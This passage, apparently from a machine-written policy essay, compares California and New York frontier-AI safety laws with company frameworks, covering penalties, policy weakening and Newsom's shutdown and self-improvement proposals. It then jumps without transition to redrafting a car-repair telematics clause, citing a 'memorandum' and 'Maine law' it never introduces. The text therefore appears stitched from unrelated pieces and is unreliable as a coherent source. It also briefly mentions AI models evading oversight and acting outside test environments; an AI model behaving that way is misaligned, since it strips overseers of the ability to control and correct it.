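| Changing | Publish material changes with a justification within 30 days | Republish after material changes, with a justification | OpenAI publishes material changes with reasons within 30 days |

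These laws fix several of the problems with the 2023 White House pledge. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a company's framework to address catastrophic risks from internal use of its models, including models it never releases. The same section imposes duties on a company that releases a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A company that adds tools to an old chat model may therefore have to act, though it could argue that it had modified only the software around the model.

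New companies come under the law without signing anything, but only once their revenue reaches $500 million. A start-up with a very capable model and few customers could stay below that threshold for some time. New York originally sorted companies by computing power and switched to revenue to match California, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Revenue is easier to verify but measures danger less directly.

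California also requires its Department of Technology to review the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, which set its scope, every year starting by January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*. New York gave a new state office the power to make rules, as Pozza, Scott and White (2026) report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Rule-making should allow quicker updates than legislation, but that depends on how willing the office is to make rules.

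The penalties are small for companies of this size. California can impose up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. New York cut its maximum penalties by 90%, so a first violation can now cost a company up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million. A company might care more about the publicity or how a court would treat the breach in a later lawsuit.

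### Can a company still weaken its policy?

The California and New York laws let a company weaken its safety policy. The company has to publish and justify any material change, but neither law requires it to get approval or to make the new version as strict as the old one. Anthropic published its reasons when it dropped its pause promise, so a rule like this would not have prevented the change.

OpenAI's framework shows how such a change could happen. Its three tiers for loss of control describe models increasingly able to act alone and evade supervision. OpenAI calls most of these tiers "exploratory" and says they may change substantially. Suppose it decided to raise the capability threshold for the highest tier. A senior official, such as the head of preparedness or the general counsel, could propose the change, and the legal department would oversee it. OpenAI would present it to a committee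 of its foundation's board and to the board of its Irish company "for oversight", a phrase that doesn't clearly give either body a veto. It would publish the change and its reasons within 30 days of the update, and could then comply in full with the weaker version.

With 30 days to publish a change, OpenAI could change the tier on a Monday and release a model on Tuesday, and the public might not see the new rule until weeks later. The text of the California section leaves room for a regulator to argue that the published version still applied in the meantime, since the law requires the company to follow its framework as well as publish it.

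Still, the California law lists ten subjects that a framework must address, so a company can lower a standard more easily than it can drop a subject. OpenAI also commits to keeping its framework "state-of-the-art" for the purposes of both the California law and the EU Code. This commitment could set a minimum standard if regulators compared the framework with the best practice elsewhere, but that minimum would fall if every company relaxed its policy together.

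The duty to give reasons also has some value. *Silent Revision* found that companies' own accounts of their revisions omitted most of the changes that weakened their commitments. A legal duty to explain every material change should make such omissions riskier, but the company first judges which changes are material.

A company can weaken its safety policy more quietly if it keeps its stronger promises in a separate document. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to address specific legal duties, but its older Preparedness Framework remains its main statement on severe risks and includes practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI identifies the new document as its framework under California's SB 53, so it could probably drop a stricter promise from the Preparedness Framework without triggering the state's rule on changes, unless the new document also included that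 promise.

The split also had the opposite effect, because regulation restored a subject that the voluntary policy had lost. OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, but the legal document covers harmful manipulation, including election interference. OpenAI's plans for addressing it are still vague.

OpenAI's document covers agents better than the White House pledge did. For models under the EU Act, OpenAI will update its published safety report if further training materially changes a model's abilities or if connecting the model to other systems materially increases the risk. That should cover a chat model that later gains control of a browser. However, OpenAI's wording on internal use looks narrower than California's. California lists a model evading oversight as one example of an internal risk, while OpenAI says its process applies to internal models "in some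 cases" and mentions only that example.

### Proposals for a firmer floor

The main current proposals would give someone other than the company control over part of an agreement's text. California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered recommendations in September 2026 after a series of incidents in which AI models acted outside their test environments. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived the idea of an emergency shutdown power, which was part of a bill Newsom vetoed in 2024.

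The recommendations came out on 18 November. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises them:

- The state would set baseline standards for every AI company.
- Companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment.
- Companies would need verified plans for shutting down a model, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency.
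- The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

A state baseline would stop a company from lowering its standards below a certain level, and testing during training would remove the dependence on release dates. Neither measure is law yet. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Xavier Becerra, California's governor-elect, promised to work with the legislature from January to carry out the recommendations. California bills usually take effect the following January, and an earlier start would typically need a two-thirds vote.

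Audits are further along, but still optional. Felix Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that one recent California law creates a class of state-approved auditors and another creates a register of them, but neither requires a developer to hire one. In Congress, a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set a federal minimum and add self-improving AI to its list of catastrophic risks.

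American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes a respectable argument for moving slowly. It defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, warns that acting too early may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. It favors letting companies design their safeguards while government bodies check their claims. The braking rule partly supports the concern about detailed standards. But a company's own policy can have the opposite problem if the company relaxes it whenever compliance is difficult.

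### Redrafting the telematics clause

The car repair memorandum is a good text on which to try these remedies, because its gap came from one clause. Clause 2(e) excluded most data that cars send over mobile networks. A replacement could describe what the data is for:

> "Repair data" means data about a vehicle's condition that its manufacturer or dealers use to detect faults or to diagnose, maintain or repair the vehicle, wherever they store the data and however they transmit it. The manufacturer shall give repair data to the owner, and to any repairer the owner chooses, as soon as it gives the data to a dealer or uses it to recommend a repair. It may charge the reasonable cost of access. It may require proof of identity and of the owner's consent under a published security standard, but may not refuse a repairer who meets that standard. This clause does not cover navigation, entertainment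 or emergency services, except for any repair data they carry. The clause expires after five years unless the parties renew it, and the repair groups' promise to oppose new laws expires with it.

When a car detects a failing battery overnight, the 2014 text usually gives the garage no claim to the data. Under the redraft, the garage gets the data when the manufacturer recommends the repair, in time to order a battery and call the customer. The clause would work equally well if cars began sending their data by satellite.

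Carmakers would object first on security, and the objection would have merit. The clause relies on a published standard but doesn't specify who writes it. Carmakers would keep much of their control over access if they wrote it themselves. Otherwise someone would have to create and pay for an independent body to write it, which can take a long time, as the fight over the Maine law shows.

Manufacturers would also object to sharing the results of their own research. A manufacturer might combine readings from a million cars to predict when a battery will fail, and a garage that paid only for access would get that prediction almost free. Limiting the clause to fault codes and sensor readings would meet this objection, but the garage might then learn of a failing battery later than the dealer.

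Garages would struggle to prove a breach. They can't see what a manufacturer does with data on its own servers, so enforcing the broad definition would require an auditor with access to them. The term "reasonable cost" would also cause disputes, as the price of repair software already does. The clause lets the owner choose whether a garage receives a constant stream of data about their car, because some drivers may not want that.

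The most serious objection is that carmakers might have refused to sign. If so, the garages were probably right to accept a narrower deal in 2014. A compromise might have kept the exclusion until half of new cars sent data wirelessly, and then applied the broader clause. Carmakers would have lost little at first, though a company that expected wireless data to become valuable would have seen what it was giving up.
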